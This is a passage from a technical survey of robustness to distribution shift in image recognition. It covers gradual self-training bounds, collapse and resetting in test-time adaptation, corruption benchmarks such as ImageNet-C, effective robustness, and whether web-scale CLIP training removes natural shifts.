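Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on the final loss for linear models with two classes. They assume that the share of each class stays constant, and that some linear model does well at every step. The loss L counts a wrong answer as 1, a confident correct answer as 0 and a hesitant correct answer as something in between. After T steps,

L_T ≤ β^(T+1) × [α₀ + (4BR + √(2 log(2T/δ))) / √n], with β = 2 / (1 − ρR).

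Here α₀ is the loss on the source, n is the number of unlabelled pictures at each step, B limits the average size of those pictures when they are treated as vectors, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. R limits the size of the model's weights, and 1/R is the margin, the distance that training is meant to keep between the pictures and the decision boundary. The smoothness assumption is that ρ, the farthest any picture has to move to turn one step's distribution into the next, is smaller than the margin.

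The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a perfect model. If every picture lies at least 1/R from the model's decision boundary and moves by less than that, the old model still labels every picture correctly. Retraining on those labels restores the margin before the next step. With an imperfect model, each round of training can multiply the errors.

The bound grows very quickly with the number of steps. If pictures move by up to a fifth of the margin, β is 2.5. Starting from a loss of 0.01 and with unlimited pictures, the bound is about 0.06 after one step, 0.39 after three and 2.44 after five, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case where the loss does grow exponentially until it reaches one half, so the rapid growth isn't just a weakness of the proof.

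Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication with addition. Their bound is

ε_T ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where ε₀ is the source error, Δ is the average distance between consecutive steps, and O and Õ hide constants and, in the second case, logarithms. The product TΔ is the length of the whole path from source to target, so a direct path is better than a roundabout one. The bound also implies that there is a best number of steps, and Wang and colleagues found one in their experiments.

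The improvement matters most when the steps are small. If pictures move by a fiftieth of the margin at each of ten steps, the older bound reaches about 25, while the new one adds roughly 0.2 to the source error, assuming its hidden constants are close to 1. With steps of a fifth of the margin, the new bound would also exceed 1 after about five steps.

*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) derives another bound and discusses ways to tighten it. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proposes a different training method and proves that, in two theoretical settings, it prevents errors from building up.

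None of these guarantees ensures that gradual self-training works when individual images change abruptly. Kumar and colleagues showed this by keeping the same source and target digits but changing the twenty steps between them. At each step, they replaced another 5% of the nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, so the mixture changed slowly but no digit appeared at an angle in between. Gradual self-training scored 33.5%, practically the same as the 33.0% from adapting directly to the target.

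Smoothness therefore has to hold for the images themselves, not just for the averages. If a new kind of vehicle replaces an old one at 5% a year, its market share grows gradually, but a recogniser may never be given an image of anything halfway between the two.

### Why continual adaptation can collapse

A deployed model may have to keep adapting for months. TENT does this by adjusting the network after each batch of pictures to lower the entropy of its predictions,

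H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. Entropy is low when the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong. A network that calls every picture "dog" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible score. If the network begins to favour dogs, the next update strengthens this preference, which makes the next batch of labels worse.

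Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested model adaptation on streams of 7.5 million ImageNet pictures in which one artificial corruption gradually replaces another, at three levels of difficulty. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same network without adaptation. The table gives the mean accuracy of a ResNet-50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
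| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for changing the weights) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (ETA with regular resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Recalculating the normalisation statistics for each batch never caused a collapse, presumably because nothing carries over from one batch to the next. Earlier, shorter tests could miss a collapse. ETA, for example, had looked stable on a stream a tenth as long.

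CoTTA was supposed to prevent this kind of failure. It trains one copy of the network, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's:

teacher_n = β × teacher_{n−1} + (1 − β) × student_n.

After n updates, the original weights make up β^n of the teacher. With the usual β of 0.999, their share is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, so it passes their mistakes on to the next student.

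Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, kept the teacher's weights fixed. With CoTTA's training loss alone, a student whose teacher was updated scored 27.3% after one pass through a sequence of corruptions, but averaged 7.9% over twenty passes. With a fixed teacher, the student scored 28.8% after one pass and averaged 31.3% over twenty. The network without adaptation scored 18.0%.

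A slower running average only delays the problem. With β at 0.9999, the full CoTTA method beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes but did much worse than it over 100. Which method seems better can therefore depend on the length of the test, and someone installing a camera rarely knows how long it will run.

Adaptation can also do harm before a model collapses. In some of Sun and colleagues' simulated drives, day turns gradually into night and then back into day. TENT improved segmentation at night, but when daylight returned, the adapted network did not regain its original daytime score, which is a serious drawback for cameras that operate day and night.

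### Resetting, and when to do it

RDumb restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or every 64,000 pictures with batches of 64. This works because ETA adapts much faster than it deteriorates. On the corruptions used for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declined slowly. The exact interval made little difference: accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 updates and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

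This crude method matched or beat all the earlier ones on average, so Press and colleagues questioned how much progress the more elaborate methods had made. But adapting with resets doesn't always improve on leaving the network alone. On the hardest stream, the accuracy of one of the nine networks they tested fell from 9.3% without adaptation to 8.0% with RDumb.

By 2026, regular resetting was still a respectable baseline but no longer the best method. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset a network only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, they average the network's raw class scores, turn the averages into probabilities q_k and calculate

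C_t = Σ_k q_k log q_k.

This is close to zero when one class dominates and very negative when the predictions are spread out. If C_t rises above its own running average, the program resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more of them when the excess is larger. A penalty also pulls important weights back towards values that worked earlier. The table gives results on the streams from the RDumb study. ROID is a newer method that continually mixes some of the original weights back in.

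| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, regular resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA, resets when needed | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, regular resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID, resets when needed | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

For ETA, about three quarters of the average gain comes from resetting at all, and the rest from resetting selectively. The advantage of selective over regular resets is largest on the hard stream, but Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of that stream, which may have slightly increased it. For ROID on the hard stream, this advantage shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.4 with a vision transformer.

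Real changes don't happen at regular intervals. When Lim and colleagues randomly varied how long each corruption lasted in a hard stream, regular resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while selective resets raised it to 21.6%.

Concentrated predictions can also be correct. A street camera may record only empty road for most of the night, and a program that treats this as collapse would reset a network that is working properly. The running average gives some protection because it rises along with the usual concentration. In a test, accuracy was 49.1% when similar labels came in clusters and 49.5% when they came in random order.

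Selective resetting has a clearer advantage when conditions recur. Lim and colleagues repeated the same four corruptions twenty times. With regular resets, ROID scored 35.6% on the first round and 35.8% on the last, so it gained almost nothing from having seen the conditions before. With selective resets, it improved from 35.7% to 43.0%.

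## Whether simulated tests and web-scale training settle the matter

Testing a recogniser on labelled pictures from every camera, compression setting and year would be slow and expensive. One shortcut is to simulate the changes in software and assume that a model that performs well on simulated changes will also perform well on real ones. Another is to train on hundreds of millions of web pictures, so that few conditions are new to the model. Both shortcuts work for some shifts and fail for others.

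### ImageNet-C and its error measure

The best-known collection of simulated shifts is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It contains ImageNet's test pictures with 15 kinds of damage, called common corruptions, each applied at five strengths.

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the random arrival of photons) and impulse noise (from bit errors).
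- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

JPEG compression and pixelation are real processing shifts. The other simulated corruptions mostly imitate a change of sensor or scene, because software adds effects such as noise or snow to a finished photograph.

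Networks may train on other distortions but not on these fifteen, since Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure accuracy on unfamiliar damage. They also wanted an average over many kinds of damage, whereas an attack looks for the worst case. If E(s,c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at strength s, its corruption error is

CE_c = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c),

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the score. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% therefore means that it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the pictures wrong.

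A network can have a low mCE because it makes fewer errors on all pictures, including clean ones. The relative mCE corrects for this by first subtracting each network's clean error. Suppose AlexNet is wrong on 78% of foggy pictures and ResNet-50 on 60%, which gives a corruption error of 77%. Their error rates on clean pictures are 43.5% and 23.9%, so fog adds 34.5 points to AlexNet's error rate and 36.1 to ResNet-50's. The relative corruption error is then 105%, which is also ResNet-50's actual average over the 15 corruptions. By this measure, the advances from AlexNet to ResNet had hardly made networks more robust, although a later design, ResNeXt-50, reached 88.6%.

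Other researchers have since added more corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes one set of ten corruptions that look as different as possible from the original ones, and another set that accounts for the three-dimensional shape of the scene.

### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether models that do well on simulated shifts also do well on natural ones.

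They first needed a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on shifted pictures, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

Their solution was to fit a curve, β, to the results of 78 standard models that had trained only on ImageNet. For a model with standard accuracy x, β(x) is the accuracy one would expect on the shifted pictures. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats this expectation:

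ρ(f) = A_shifted(f) − β(A_standard(f)).

For example, ImageNetV2 is a second test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million extra pictures, lost 7.5 points of accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. A standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would lose 8.6 points, so EfficientNet-L2's effective robustness is 8.6 − 7.5 = 1.1 points.

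A model with an effective robustness of zero still loses as much accuracy as a standard model would. High effective robustness doesn't necessarily make a model useful. Models trained to resist attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one test with video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions of these models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, because the training had lowered their accuracy on everything.

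### Little transfer to natural shifts

For the standard models, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and nearly as well on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95), which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Most models with special augmentation, adversarial training or a modified architecture stayed close to the standard models' curves.

Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. For attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural test sets.

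Some of those sets are not strictly natural, because they use images chosen to make a model fail. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and two of the video tests score each model on its worst frame in a short stretch. This doesn't affect the figure of 0.24, because ImageNetV2's pictures were not selected this way.

A better objection is that ImageNetV2 contains no particular change of camera, weather or compression, so there is little reason to expect a test with artificial fog to predict accuracy on it. The result is strong evidence against using an average over corruptions as a measure of general robustness, but much weaker evidence about whether artificial blur can stand in for real blur.

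Some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, did correlate better with the natural dataset shifts, so testing on them can help identify models that may do poorly under those shifts. But models trained on brightened or blurred pictures had no substantial effective robustness to the natural shifts.

Training on larger and more varied collections was the main exception. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures as EfficientNet-L2 had −0.23, so size alone was not enough. Reducing the number of ImageNet training pictures by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, as did removing classes. Apparently, adding more pictures of the same sort raises accuracy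 but not effective robustness, which only a different mixture can improve.

### The case for corruption tests

Training on simulated damage helps with some natural shifts. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found that training with software-altered pictures improved accuracy on photographs with real blur and on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Taori and colleagues confirmed the ImageNet-R result, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points for a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. This may be because the altered pictures teach a network to depend less on natural texture, which many renditions lack. But the same two augmentations did not help with the changed camera settings in ImageNet-ES.

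Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that the choice of corruptions explains much of the poor prediction. If training on one corruption also protects a network against another, a benchmark that includes both partly tests the same thing twice. They used this overlap to sort 40 corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and spatial transformations. Then they built thousands of random benchmarks and calculated how well 21 networks' losses on each correlated with their losses on natural test sets.

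| Natural test set | 6 corruptions from 2 groups | 6 corruptions from 6 groups | 18 corruptions from 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Drawing the same number of corruptions from more groups improved the prediction on every test set, so variety matters. However, even the narrowest benchmarks had correlations far above 0.24, which suggests that variety is not the main reason the results differ from those of the earlier study.

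Laugros and colleagues measured the plain loss of accuracy, not effective robustness. A network that is better in general may lose less accuracy on both kinds of test, which would produce a correlation without any special robustness. They state that the networks' standard accuracies were comparable, but the set ranges from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101. Their correlations are useful for choosing among finished networks, but they are weaker evidence that making a network more robust to corruptions will make it more robust to natural shifts.

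### The argument from web-scale training

The exception for large, varied collections suggests a more ambitious solution of training on pictures from the whole web. The argument that this removes natural shifts has three premises.

1. The web covers the target: the training pictures include the conditions in which people will use the model.
2. The model recognises objects equally well in all the conditions that its training pictures cover.
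3. People use the model only in those conditions.

If all three hold, the target is part of the source, and any remaining errors come from pictures that are difficult in themselves.

The image-text model CLIP made this argument popular. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model chose among class names without any training on ImageNet's labels and shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. After full training on those labels, its effective robustness was almost entirely gone.

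The training pictures seem to be the main reason for the gains. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the contrastive loss as the primary cause. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models trained on any of several web collections were robust to ImageNet's natural shifts, but those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that changing the source of the pictures can improve effective robustness.

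Part of CLIP's advantage may come from how researchers measured it. The curve β comes from models trained on ImageNet, which do especially well on ImageNet's own test pictures. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy understates its general ability, and the curve predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted pictures. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore predicts shifted accuracy from several standard test sets at once, chosen to cover the training data of all the models. These predictions were usually more accurate, including for CLIP.

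In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests.

### Removing near-copies

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images may contain the test images themselves or near-duplicates of them. For example, 3.1% of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection often used to train CLIP models, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

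Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether such pictures explain CLIP's success. They used a version of LAION that they had deduplicated, with about half the original pictures, and added ImageNet's training pictures. Then they filtered it for each test set as follows.

1. An existing CLIP model turns every picture into a list of features, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how alike the pictures are in content and style.
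2. For each test picture, the program finds the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
3. It deletes every web picture that is even more similar to the test picture than that one.
4. The team trains a new CLIP model from scratch on what is left.

After filtering, the web collection contains nothing closer to any test picture than ImageNet does.

| Test set | Pictures removed, of 201 million | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
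|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |

The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the loss of 5.4 points on sketches, because halving LAION by removing duplicates had lowered accuracy by less than one point. The near-copies therefore did help, but only slightly. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. The filtered CLIP model scored about 31 points higher.

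The original model correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in the training data, and 35% of those with no similar picture there. That difference overstates the effect of the duplicates, presumably because sketches with many lookalikes on the web also tend to be typical and easy to label.

### Removing a whole domain

Filtering out near-copies of a sketched dog leaves sketches of cats, cars and other dogs in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the earlier filtered collection, or about 11 million pictures, and then removed the whole domain of renditions.

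The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted a picture as natural if it had fine, realistic texture, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and made them strict enough that 98% of the pictures accepted in a check were classified correctly. This produced collections of 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. The researchers also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets.

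Finally, they trained the same CLIP design on four collections of 57 million pictures each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

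Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by 21.8 points, to less than half. Accuracy on natural pictures rose slightly, so the filtered collection was not worse in general. The strict filter also removed many ambiguous pictures, but their removal can't be the main cause of the drop, because putting back only clear renditions restored all of the lost accuracy. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures.

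The two experiments are consistent because CLIP needs training pictures in the same style as the test pictures, but not near-copies of them. With some sketches in training, it can combine what it has learned about sketches with what it has learned about dogs from photographs. Models trained on more natural pictures also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

This result supports the first premise but counts against the hope that web-scale training works beyond it. If the web has plenty of sketches, a web-trained model will handle sketches, and its users have no reason to care whether this counts as generalisation. But the model handles them because they have become part of the source data, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the same accuracy on pictures from a new kind of sensor.

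Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for other domains and larger collections, but they tested only renditions. Nobody seems to have removed, for example, every infrared or head-worn picture from a web collection and retrained a model on the rest. Differences in sensor or processing may be harder to filter, because a strongly compressed photograph or one from an old phone differs only in degree from other photographs.

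### How well web pictures cover ordinary damage

Web-scale training has also made ImageNet-C less useful for testing models on unfamiliar image damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found web pictures with noise, blur, weather effects and compression like those in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score well only because it trained on similar pictures.

One benchmark uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated pictures, cutting it into bent vertical lines or covering it with stickers. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the distorted pictures were about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new distortions, compared with an average of about 10 on older tests. The distortions were also difficult for GPT-4o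 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, but the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people who labelled the same kinds of pictures.

The difficulty was partly intentional, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged existing models and adjusted the strongest level until either people or a particular network could only guess. LAION-C is therefore not a natural shift, and low scores on it don't predict how a model will do with images from a new camera. It matters here mainly because it suggests that the first premise is sound for common kinds of damage.

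### What remains in current models

The second premise is weaker, because including a condition in the training data has not made models as accurate in that condition as in others. Wang and colleagues compared networks ranging from early convolutional ones to recent large models and found that robustness to corruptions does not necessarily grow with the amount of training data. The web-trained OpenCLIP lost about 16 points on the automatic exposures in ImageNet-ES, even though the web contains many badly exposed photographs.

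Vision-language models show a similar pattern. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common corruptions and attributes this to how often such pictures appear in training. Noise, motion blur, poor focus and snow affected them more. The damage showed less in the models' answers than in their internal features, but this is only partly reassuring, because the answers made poor use of the visual information even for clean pictures.

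*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested a wider range of damage, including geometric changes and resizing artefacts, and found mainly that models are highly sensitive to both. Many models cut a picture into a grid of patches before processing it, so a small geometric change can alter the contents of every patch. The finding agrees with the experiments in which a single extra row of pixels changed a model's answer. A test with only the traditional noise, blur and weather can therefore miss a current model's main weakness.

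Accuracy alone can hide some of the damage. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions at five strengths. Mild corruption sometimes raised a model's accuracy but made the probabilities it gave to the options less reliable. Suppose compression corrects five of a model's 100 answers and makes three others wrong. Accuracy rises by two points, but eight answers have changed for no good reason. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers respond to corruption, so such changes will be rarer in ordinary use.

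No single figure describes the remaining loss, because these benchmarks use different pictures, questions and strengths of damage. Some kinds of processing can still lower scores by about ten points, as JPEG compression did for Gemini 3 Flash on pictures of text. Models also still have trouble with small details in large photographs when a service shrinks the picture.

The third premise is the hardest to guarantee. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, notes that accuracy may fall sharply on medical images, charts, documents, screenshots, and images with unusual lighting or viewpoints, even for models that do well on everyday photographs. Some of these are common on the web, but a hospital's scans or a factory's inspection pictures rarely appear there. No collection can include objects designed after it was made, and even CLIP lost up to 5.5% between photographs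 from different years.
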